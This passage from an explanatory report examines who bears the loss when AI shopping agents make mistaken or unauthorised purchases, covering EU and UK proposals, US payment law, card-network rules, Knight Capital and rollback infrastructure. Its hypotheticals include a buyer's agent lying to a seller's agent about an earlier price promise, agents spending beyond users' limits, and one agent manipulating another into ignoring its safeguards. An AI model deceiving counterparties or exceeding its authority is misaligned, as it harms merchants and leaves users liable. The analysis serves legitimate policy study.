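Article 22 limits when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own. If the assistant's behavior departs from reasonable expectations, the consumer may not have to accept the result. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders, who may have had nothing to do with the malfunction. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, cautioned that some of the rules might go too far and hold back innovation. One argument for the institute's approach is that a consumer can rarely inspect or repair the software, while its supplier is usually better placed to prevent a malfunction. But releasing the consumer from the purchase leaves the loss with the trader, unless the trader can recover it from the supplier.

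The institute is also working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses can put in their contracts, since legislation is likely to take time. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome. It is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. Companies can compare an agent's action with limits in their contract, with what the parties could reasonably expect, or with the settings the agent's user chose.

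The choice of definition matters when an agent relies on stale data. A selling agent that quotes from an old price list may have followed its settings, so the definition based on settings would probably hold the seller to that price. If the contract set a minimum price, a sale below it would count as unexpected.

The draft then gives companies four options for dealing with an unexpected outcome:

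- The agent's user does not have to honour it.
- The user can object promptly, and both companies review the action and decide whether to release the user.
- The user does not have to honour it and must promptly notify the other company, but can choose to accept it instead.
- The user can escape only by giving prompt notice, and otherwise has to honour it.

The last option does the most to discourage a company from waiting to see whether the market moves in its favour. Asking both companies to agree is friendlier but gives little protection against a counterparty that has just made a large profit. Whichever option they choose, the companies generally can't use their contract to take goods from later buyers who never signed it.

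### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would regulate consumers' shopping agents directly. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet agreed on it, and its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm William Fry, describes the main provision, Article 26. It covers businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts without human intervention, from a shop's own assistant to an independent agent that buys from many merchants. Consumers must choose one of three levels of confirmation when they first use the agent, and can change it at any time:

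- They confirm every contract.
- They confirm only certain contracts, using criteria they set, such as a maximum price.
- They let the agent act without confirmation.

If consumers have chosen to confirm, the agent must first show them key information about the contract. Article 26 does not cover financial services, and Article 27 relaxes the information duties when both sides of a sale use automated systems.

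A price criterion would catch the £250 running shoes in Proskauer's example but not Wagman's family holiday, which stayed within its budget. Confirmation would have prevented the holiday mistake only if somebody had checked the dates. Consumers who turn confirmation off can't check ordinary purchases before they go through.

If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer for confirmation, whatever level the consumer chose. The William Fry lawyers point out that an agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time it proposed a purchase involving a conflict. This should make it harder for a developer to secretly steer purchases toward a favoured shop, but it doesn't address false statements by the merchant's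 own agent.

A breach of these duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread infringements.

National law would probably still decide whether a mistaken purchase stands. The proposed regulation would replace the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which leaves the validity of contracts to national law. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the regulation as carrying over the directive's substance. Consumers harmed by an unfair practice can already claim compensation and sometimes end the contract. But if the agent's provider broke the rules and an innocent shop made the sale, a claim against the provider might not undo the purchase.

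The European consumer organisation BEUC had hoped for more clarity on this point. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked legislators to clarify the rules on AI contracting and raised the problem of unexpected actions. On the day the proposal appeared, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) listed AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal's level of protection still needed careful study.

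### Whether existing law is enough

UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because some people involved in drafting it did not want it at all. They thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions, and that a special provision might interfere with basic legal concepts and established trade practice. UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same law to a contract however the parties made it, and its guide acknowledges that Article 8 departs from this policy. If a sales clerk and an AI agent quoted the same wrong price, the law could apply different tests to the two sales.

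Others replied that some countries could use a provision to supplement their existing law. Kern notes in a paper on the Model Law that UNCITRAL's earlier instruments did not address autonomous actions by AI. The compromise lets each country decide whether to adopt Article 8, and those that do also keep their ordinary rules on mistake.

The objection is strongest in the United States, where a mistaken party can often already rescind if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. Article 8 would make more difference in Singapore, where such constructive knowledge is not enough by itself. It would not speed up litigation much in either country, because a judge would still have to consider "all the circumstances". UETA's rules on review pages and security procedures are narrower but should be much quicker to apply.

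European consumers can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove a mistake. The recitals to the Digital Fairness Act proposal confirm that using an agent does not waive consumer rights. For an unsuitable television, this right of withdrawal is probably better than any rule about errors. But it generally does not cover flights or hotel bookings for specific dates, so it would not help Wagman's family, and businesses do not have it.

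### The tablet sale under UETA

UETA's right for individuals would not help the wholesaler, because no human dealt directly with the buyer's agent. It also would not help if a clerk had typed $40 instead of $400 into the price records, because the clerk would have made the error in the wholesaler's own system, not in dealing with the buyer's agent.

The rule on security procedures could help the wholesaler if the two companies had agreed beforehand on a way to catch errors. Suppose every offer had to include the manufacturer's list price, and the buyer's agent had to query any offer below half of it. The wholesaler's system attaches a list price of $450, but the buyer's agent skips the comparison and accepts $40. The wholesaler has a good argument for cancelling because it followed the procedure and the buyer would have caught the error had it done so too. If the wholesaler's system had failed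 to attach the list price, the wholesaler would have no such right.

The buyer could still object that Section 10 covers only errors in a transmission. The price was wrong in the wholesaler's records before the agent sent it, and the message arrived exactly as the agent wrote it. The wholesaler would answer that the offer was an electronic record containing an error, like an order in which someone had typed the wrong quantity. It isn't clear from the text which of them is right.

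Without an agreed procedure, the wholesaler can fall back only on the law of mistake. Section 10 also leaves the 600 resold tablets to other law. Even if the wholesaler cancelled the sale, it might recover only money for them.

The outcome changes if a person places the order. A sole trader might buy tablets on the wholesaler's website at the correct price of $400 each but type 1,000 instead of 100, raising the bill from $40,000 to $400,000. If the site had no review page, the trader could cancel by promptly notifying the wholesaler and returning the tablets. But the trader would lose this right after reselling even a few of them, because the trader would then have benefited from the order.

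In the version where the buyer's agent lies about an earlier promise, the security procedure would catch the $40 price, provided that agent actually ran the check. It would miss the lie that lowers the price to $389, because the wholesaler's agent meant to send that price and the message arrived unchanged. The wholesaler would then have to sue for misrepresentation. Article 8 of the Model Law might not help either, since the wholesaler could reasonably have expected its agent to give a 2.75% discount.

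## The case for reversing the payment instead of the contract

A shopper who pays by card can often get the money back without anyone deciding whether the contract was valid. The shopper complains to the bank, which reclaims the payment from the shop through a chargeback. This may be the only remedy worth pursuing for many agent purchases, because the sums are too small to justify a lawsuit.

A price rule needs authority over both sides, and a card network has it because the banks and shops that use the network agree to its rules. Chargebacks move only money, so they don't affect anyone who has since bought the goods. The networks also work on a large scale, with Visa analysing more than 200 billion transactions a year to stop fraud, according to its *Security and Trust*.

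### A chargeback, step by step

Suppose an agent orders an $80 water filter and the shop sends a broken one. The details vary between networks and types of complaint, but a dispute generally goes like this:

1. The cardholder reports the problem to the issuer, the bank that provided the card.
2. The issuer picks a reason code, the network's label for a type of complaint, such as fraud, non-delivery or faulty goods. It files the dispute and often gives the cardholder a temporary credit.
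3. The network passes the dispute to the acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments. The $80 goes back to the issuer, and the acquirer takes it from the shop.
4. The shop accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a delivery record.
5. The issuer reviews the evidence. If the two banks still disagree, they can ask the network for a final ruling.

If the cardholder denies authorising the payment, the merchant usually bears the loss unless it can produce enough evidence that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The law firm expects that merchants without an accepted way to prove this will use their existing fraud controls to block agents.

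A chargeback reverses the payment but does not cancel the contract. A shop that believes the customer still owes $80 can pursue the debt, but doing so would rarely be worth the cost. A shop with many chargebacks also risks penalties, or losing the company that processes its card payments, so it may give a refund even when the complaint is weak.

### Debit and credit cards under US law

American consumers have legal rights in addition to the networks' rules. Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services to merchants, summarises the two tests and their limits:

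| | Debit (Regulation E) | Credit (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| A payment is unauthorised if | Someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority, and the consumer did not benefit | Someone used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder did not benefit |
| The most a consumer can lose | $50 after a report within two business days, or $500 after a later one. There is no limit on later transfers if the consumer misses the 60-day deadline | $50, or the amount taken before the consumer told the issuer if that is less |
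| Deadline | 60 days from the statement | 60 days from the first statement that shows a billing error |

These limits protect owners well against theft. If someone steals a debit card and spends $900, an owner who reports the theft the next day loses at most $50. But if the owner's own agent spends $900 on the wrong laptop, the owner may have to pay the full amount.

The reason is the official interpretation of Regulation E, which addresses consumers who hand a card to someone such as a relative or co-worker. If that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer use the card. The law firm Goodwin, in its alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, considers the legal position between customers and banks largely settled, whether the recipient of the credentials was "human or AI". Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues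 disagree in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* They consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access to an account meets the authorisation requirement, and point out that the regulation leaves open what happens if the agent violates its instructions.

Part of the difficulty is that Regulation E refers to "a person other than the consumer". If an AI agent is only a tool, the consumer started the payment. If the company behind the agent counts as the other person, the company resembles the co-worker with the borrowed card. The consumer could argue that the company never had actual authority to exceed a $100 limit, but the official interpretation seems to reject that argument. So the consumer probably pays on either reading, at least until a court or regulator treats AI agents differently.

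FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer allowed the agent to use the account but disputes the purchase. Under Regulation E, all that matters is whether the payment was authorised, and the law firm thinks it may well have been. When Chargeflow checked in November 2026, it found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation. It also reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had asked the bureau to protect consumers' right to correct errors when they use an approved agent.

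Credit card users may find it harder to show that a payment was unauthorised. Apparent authority is easier to establish than actual authority, so Goodwin thinks a payment could count as authorised even if the agent exceeded its instructions. But Regulation Z also lets them dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The issuer investigates and must resolve the complaint within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most.

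This second right suits cases where the filter is broken much better than cases where the agent misread an instruction. If the agent ordered the wrong filter and the shop sent it, the shop delivered what the agent had agreed to buy. The consumer might refuse to accept the filter, but a court could find that the agent had already accepted the purchase on the consumer's behalf. Goodwin also worries about consumers who simply dislike what an agent chose and claim there was a delivery problem. If the bank believes them, the merchant usually bears the loss even though it did nothing wrong.

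### What a signed mandate records

Card networks usually classify online payments by who starts them. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the customer is present and can prove their identity, for example with a code from a text message. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a monthly subscription, the shop charges a stored card with permission the customer gave earlier. FBT Gibbons points out that a purchase by an agent that has been waiting for a price to fall fits neither category. The customer is absent when the agent buys, and may never have dealt with the shop before.

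A signed mandate can supply the missing proof of permission. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, an Intent Mandate records the user's instructions in advance, and a Cart Mandate records approval of a specific purchase. Suppose a user asks for running shoes for no more than $100:

- The user's device signs the instructions with a secret key that belongs to the user.
- The agent finds a pair for $92, and the user signs a second record with the item, the price and the shop.
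- The shop and the banks check the signatures. If anyone has changed the price or the item since the user signed, the check fails.

A newer version of AP2 supports purchases when the user is not present. The bank then has to rely on the instructions the user signed earlier, so their precision matters a great deal.

In March 2026, Mastercard announced a related system that it had developed with Google, called Verifiable Intent. Chargeflow describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity and instructions to what the agent did. Its selective disclosure feature lets a party see only some of the details. A shop could perhaps confirm that a purchase was within the user's limit without learning that the user would have paid more.

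A mandate should quickly settle the case of the £250 running shoes, but it is much less useful if the agent followed every recorded instruction and still made a foolish purchase. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The passenger could say that a usable connection was an obvious condition of the request, but the mandate would show only that nobody wrote that condition down.

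TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* lists what a fair decision would require: the user's original request, the agent's interpretation of it, and the agent's reason for choosing one option over another. The networks' public dispute guides have no place for this evidence and no reason code for agent errors. Even if a bank collected the evidence, someone would still have to judge whether the agent's interpretation was sensible, and a bank that handles disputes in bulk may not be good at that.

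The signature can also turn a misunderstanding into evidence against the user. If the agent in Proskauer's dog food example puts its order for 101 two-packs in a mandate and the user signs without reading it, the shop has strong proof that the user agreed. Keeping the user's original words with the mandate would help expose the error. No court or regulator had tested this kind of record when Klungness and colleagues wrote about it.

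### The card networks' rules for agents

Visa released its framework for agents on 18 April 2026, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, note. The current rules are in section 4.1.23 of the Visa Core Rules, in the edition of 24 October 2026. According to Chargeflow, which goes through the section clause by clause, a company that offers a purchasing agent must do the following:

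- It gets the cardholder's consent and verifies their identity before the agent stores card details or acts on payment instructions.
- It gives the instructions an expiry date.
- It lets the agent buy only according to criteria the cardholder set.
- It keeps a confirmation of each order available for at least 120 days.

Visa can disqualify a company from the programme. But the section TinyFish quotes also makes the cardholder responsible for whatever the agent's provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

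An agent that pays £250 despite a $100 limit therefore breaks Visa's rules, but the cardholder remains responsible for the purchase. The section creates no new dispute procedure and the existing rules still apply, so the cardholder presumably has the same rights as someone who ordered the shoes themselves. That person could dispute the purchase if the shoes never arrived, but not because they had meant to buy cheaper ones. A network's rules also can't take away rights under federal law, and Goodwin notes that they don't prevent customers from suing the agent's provider for breach of contract.

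Visa's position is easier to defend from the viewpoint of a shop that never saw the user's instructions, because the shop can cite it as a rule when a customer blames the software. But under this rule, the agent's provider has little direct reason to pay for mistakes, apart from the threat of disqualification and the risk of losing customers.

Mastercard has said less about liability. Its public processing rules did not mention agents as of April 2026, so FBT Gibbons thought banks would have to infer who is liable from older rules on stored cards, authentication and disputes. Mastercard added tools in September, including a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment, but its announcement did not mention disputes.

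American Express has promised to cover some agent errors itself. On 14 April 2026 American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it described as the first commitment of its kind in the industry. The protection applies "in the future", and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out preliminary terms:

- The customer has a US credit card from American Express, and the agent is registered with the company and uses its developer tools.
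- The agent has sent American Express a record of the purchase that the customer wanted and approved.
- The purchase differs from that record.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase to the merchant, where possible.

For an eligible error, the company would cover the full price and other reasonable charges directly caused by the error. But it may refuse claims about subjective requests, such as those for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one. It can also change the terms at any time.

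American Express's cover would treat the customer with the £250 shoes much more generously than Visa's rule. It would help Wagman's family, whose agent booked the wrong weekend, only if the record included the dates. Excluding subjective requests protects the company from having to pay whenever a holiday disappoints, but users most need an agent to interpret those requests.

American Express is unusually well placed to try this because it often acts as the issuer, network and acquirer for the same purchase, so it can see both sides of a dispute without asking another bank for records. Its terms do not specify whether the company would bear the cost or try to recover it from the agent's provider.

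The networks are also working on common standards through EMVCo, the technical body that the major card companies own. EMVCo published a draft Agentic Payments Framework on 1 September 2026 and took comments until the end of the month. According to Chargeflow, the draft gives payment platforms a common way to interpret what a consumer has authorised over time. EMVCo may later work on tools for identifying agents and marking their transactions. A shared format would make mandates easier to compare, but it would not determine who pays when an agent misunderstands one. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, likewise describes the division of losses between merchants, issuers and agent platforms under the networks' programmes as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond simple fraud.

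Agents are already spending real money while these questions remain open. In July 2026 Visa announced live agent purchases from independent European merchants, and TinyFish counted more than 30 participating issuers. Visa authenticated the payments with passkeys, which typically let a user give approval with a fingerprint or face scan. That approval is good evidence that the user allowed the agent to buy, but much weaker evidence that the user wanted what it bought.

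### The UK Treasury consultation

UK law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it in the way the payer and the payment company had agreed. Payment companies usually bear the loss on unauthorised payments, unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. An agent can start a payment for someone else, but it is unclear whether the user has consented to a purchase outside their instructions.

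The UK Treasury asked for views on this in the *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July. The government acknowledges that the current regulations, from 2017, "may not fully facilitate" payments by AI agents. In Question 15, it asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

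The document proposes no answer, though the choice would have large consequences. If the law treated a purchase over the user's limit as unauthorised, payment companies would often have to refund it. They would probably insist on mandates with precise limits and might refuse agents that could not provide them. If the law treated the purchase as authorised because the user had chosen to use an agent, customers would bear more of the losses and might be slower to trust agents with their money.

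The government has separately committed to removing its detailed requirements for authenticating payments so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more flexible ones. This may make it easier for agents to pay, but it does not settle who bears the loss from a payment the user did not want. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would instead regulate the businesses that offer agents to consumers.

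### Whether AI providers should bear the loss

In November 2026, banks and regulators were arguing over who should bear these losses. At the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear them when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports the remark and also describes a difficulty for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

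*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a business speaker's blog, reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are also trying to keep agents out of customer accounts, and that financial services lawyers expect lawsuits over consumer protection law.

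Regulators may not accept this. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that they are examining whether banks' liability policies are fair. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial regulator, said in June that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grew. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was too early for laws on AI agents, but he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

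The attorney's proposal is strongest when an agent breaks a clear limit. The provider can test its software against such limits and fix a fault for every user at once, whereas a bank can only reimburse customers one at a time. A provider that had to pay for a £250 pair of shoes would have good reason to enforce the user's $100 limit.

The proposal is harder to apply to vague requests. If a provider had to refund every hotel booking that a user disliked, it would be covering matters of taste, and some users would take advantage of this. The provider might respond by asking users to approve more details before each purchase. Goodwin thinks asking users to review each merchant's terms would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive. Contracts could also divide the losses in advance, although the firm expects large merchants to be much more successful than small ones at shifting the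 risk to an agent's provider.

### Wires and stablecoin payments

This assumes that somebody can take the money back. Wire transfers and business payment orders in the United States follow Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that the states have adopted in nearly identical form. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it, as Goodwin explains.

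Suppose a company's agent uses the correct credentials to wire $40,000 for equipment the company does not want. The bank has followed the procedure, so the company can't expect it to refund the money. The company can ask the seller for a refund or sue the seller, but it can't dispute the payment the way a cardholder can dispute a charge.

Coinbase's x402 protocol lets agents pay over the web with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually against a currency such as the dollar. A website replies to an agent's request with a demand for payment, the agent sends a signed payment, and the transfer settles at once. FBT Gibbons points out that neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse the transfer.

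Stablecoin payments are slightly less final than the blockchain transfers that defenders of completed deals rely on, because many issuers can freeze or reverse them. But issuers usually do so only after a court order or a request from the authorities, and consumers have no standard way to ask. An issuer might help freeze stolen money, but it is unlikely to step in when an agent has bought the wrong filter.

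The law does not fill the gap for consumers either. Klungness and colleagues note that nobody has extended Regulation E's protections to payments made entirely in cryptocurrency. UK payment rules do not currently cover stablecoins. The government intends to bring some of them, initially those issued in the UK, into the same system as ordinary payments, and has asked whether the rules on business conduct suit them.

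Sellers have good reason to like payments that nobody can reverse, because they avoid chargebacks. Klungness and colleagues also mention easier cross-border payments and very small transactions. For a purchase of a few cents, a right to dispute the payment would probably cost more than it was worth. But an agent that bought a $900 laptop with a stablecoin to save a small fee could leave its user with no practical way to recover the money. A user might therefore want to limit which payment methods an agent can use as well as how much it can spend.

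### The tablet sale and the card network

Suppose the buyer paid the wholesaler the $40,000 by card. In the version with the outdated price, a chargeback can't make up the wholesaler's shortfall, because it returns money to the payer, and here that is the buyer, who made the profit.

The wholesaler could refund the $40,000, but that would increase its loss unless the buyer also returned the tablets. It could not simply charge the card another $360 for each tablet, because the buyer never agreed to that payment and could reverse it with a chargeback.

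The buyer might even resell the 600 tablets and then dispute the original payment, claiming that its agent had no authority to make the purchase. Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility would help the wholesaler, as would a mandate that allowed the agent to buy 1,000 tablets.

If the mistake had been the buyer's, a chargeback would not necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose the price was the correct $400, but the buyer's agent ordered 1,000 tablets when the company wanted 100. The wholesaler delivered what the agent ordered, so none of the usual grounds for a chargeback applies. A company might well pay for a $400,000 purchase by wire, and then it could not request a chargeback at all. Its best hope would be that the wholesaler agreed to take back 900 tablets.

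In the version where the buyer's agent lies about an earlier promise of a $40 price, the wholesaler is deceived but still has no payment to reverse. The buyer's mandate might be useful evidence if it included an instruction to get a low price by any means. But the wholesaler might see only part of the mandate, and an ordinary instruction to buy tablets for less than $350 would not be evidence of the lie.

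## The case for stopping agents early and building in undo

Most of the remedies discussed so far begin after the tablets have changed hands, and each has trouble with the 600 that the buyer has resold. A deal is much easier to repair before settlement, when both sides still have what they started with and no later customer is involved. People who favor acting early want to limit what an agent can do alone, halt it when it misbehaves, and plan how to reverse each step before the agent takes it.

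Securities firms have long experience with such controls. They also have the best-known example of what happens without them.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, the firm that had told the SEC in 2010 that it preferred general principles to numerical rules, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the router went wrong on 1 August 2012, the first day of a new NYSE programme for retail investors:

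1. The router still contained an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again.
2. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
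3. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. On seven servers, orders with this marker started the new program. On the eighth they started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.
4. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges after it had already filled the customers' orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

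Knight could have found the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an internal account that had a $2 million limit. But nobody had connected the limit to the router, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost at once.

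Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well. This is a good argument for halting a system before diagnosing it.

Cancelling trades did little to help Knight. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reports that the exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six. According to the notice quoted by KALW (2012), trades in those six were cancelled only if they were at least 30% away from that day's opening price and took place between 9:30 and 10:15. Most of Knight's trades were at less extreme prices, so it had to keep most of what it had bought. Mary Schapiro,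 who chaired the SEC, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that clear rules on which trades could be cancelled had given the market certainty.

Knight had received a warning the year before. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used weekend test data to set real prices on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether others could fail similarly. The SEC also found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data, the fault behind the wholesaler's $40 tablets.

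### What the trading rules require

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted after the Flash Crash to catch erroneous orders, already applied to Knight. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires their systems to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, that exceed sensible limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. It applies these tests to single orders and to groups of orders over a short period, which matters because each of Knight's orders might have looked harmless alone.

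The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what SEC (2013) calls the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Partly because of such failures, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* advises firms to ask whether their limits would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios.

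European rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have several controls:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range, and other limits cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages sent.
- A throttle counts how many times a strategy has run. After a preset number, the system shuts itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
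- Monitoring software alerts staff within five seconds of an unexpected event.
- A kill switch lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue.

The throttle would have suited Knight's fault particularly well, because it counts repetitions and does not need to detect what is wrong with them. An alert alone would have been less useful, because somebody would have had to read it while Knight, at that morning's average pace, took on about $12 million in unwanted positions every five seconds.

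A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping all of them. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, describes an effective kill switch as essential. Trading venues need one too, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request if the member's own systems can't.

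A kill switch cancels only unexecuted orders. It could have stopped Knight's router after one minute and prevented further mistakes, but reversing the trades already made would have required another remedy.

These rules apply to AI agents that trade shares through a broker, because the broker must check every order, but no equivalent rule applies when the same agent buys furniture. Even in finance, supervisors have applied the requirements unevenly. To make supervision more consistent, ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February that covers pre-trade controls and touches on AI.

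### Limits and kill switches for AI agents

Companies have started to sell similar controls for other agents. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes the security company CrowdStrike's kill switch and reports that Microsoft and Cisco are also building safeguards. One difficulty is that an agent acts through a real employee's login, so if it pays a supplier twice, the payment looks like the employee's work. Stopping the agent without locking out the employee requires a record of which of them acted, much as the European rule requires algorithms to be identified.

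Financial technology firms are also issuing company cards for agents, with permissions that range from a single purchase to a recurring budget. An agent can stay within its card's limit and still buy something the company never authorised, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out.

A limit on total spending catches some errors that a limit on each order misses. Suppose an agent may spend $500 on one order and $1,000 in a day, and a fault makes it repeatedly order a $450 office chair that the company wanted only once. Each order is under the $500 limit, but the third would bring the day's total to $1,350, so the system refuses it. The company gets one extra chair instead of fifty, but it still needs a planned way to reverse that purchase.

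### Compensating actions

Inside a single database, software can group several changes and discard them all if one fails. That doesn't work well for a purchase involving a warehouse, a bank and a courier, because each keeps its own records and won't freeze them while the others finish. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long database job into smaller steps that take effect one by one, and pairing each step with a compensating action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

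For example, suppose a school wants 50 tablets at $400 each, with set-up included, and the wholesaler's agent arranges the order:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve 50 tablets at the warehouse | Release the tablets | Nothing, unless another customer went elsewhere |
| 2 | Charge the school's card $20,000 | Refund $20,000 | Two entries on the card statement |
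| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking | A $20 cancellation fee |
| 4 | Hire a technician to set up the tablets | None needed, because this step fails | |

No technician is available, and the school does not want the tablets without one. The agent cancels the courier, refunds the card and then releases the tablets. Undoing steps in reverse order is safer because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent released the tablets first, the courier might arrive to collect goods that the warehouse had promised to somebody else.

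The wholesaler ends up $20 worse off, and the school has been without its $20,000 for a while. Compensation brings the parties close to where they started but doesn't erase what happened. It can also fail, for instance if the school has closed the card account, so the agent needs a person to turn to. A designer can reduce these problems by putting the steps that are hardest to reverse last. Here the agent should have looked for a technician before charging the card.

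### The rollback proposal

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose a shared "rollback infrastructure" that would include tools to void or undo an agent's actions and a standard way to request a reversal. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into ignoring its safeguards. The users would agree on the monitor beforehand, so a victim would not have to persuade the other side to reverse the deal.

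The proposal has limits that Chan and colleagues acknowledge:

- Nobody can undo some actions, such as a physical injury caused by a robot. Prevention or compensation may be better for these.
- Merchants may resist, because they can't predict demand if customers' agents cancel orders at widely varying rates.
- Somebody has to review the requests, which takes human or AI labour.
- Developers and users may supervise their agents less carefully if reversal is easy. Insurance with premiums and deductibles could leave them with part of the cost.

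They suggest that governments could step in if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, as US law did with disputes over fraudulent card payments.

They also consider rollbacks immediately useful even if few organisations adopt them. This is true when an agent damages its company's own files or payroll records. It is much less true of a sale, because the wholesaler can restore its price list by itself but needs the buyer or the warehouse to recover its stock.

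### How much exists

Researchers have written far more about how agents act than about how to reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next and finds a rollback mechanism in 27, or about 6%. That count includes mechanisms that restore an agent's own memory, compensate for a half-finished task, or reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Mechanisms that reverse outside effects are rarer than the 6% figure suggests.

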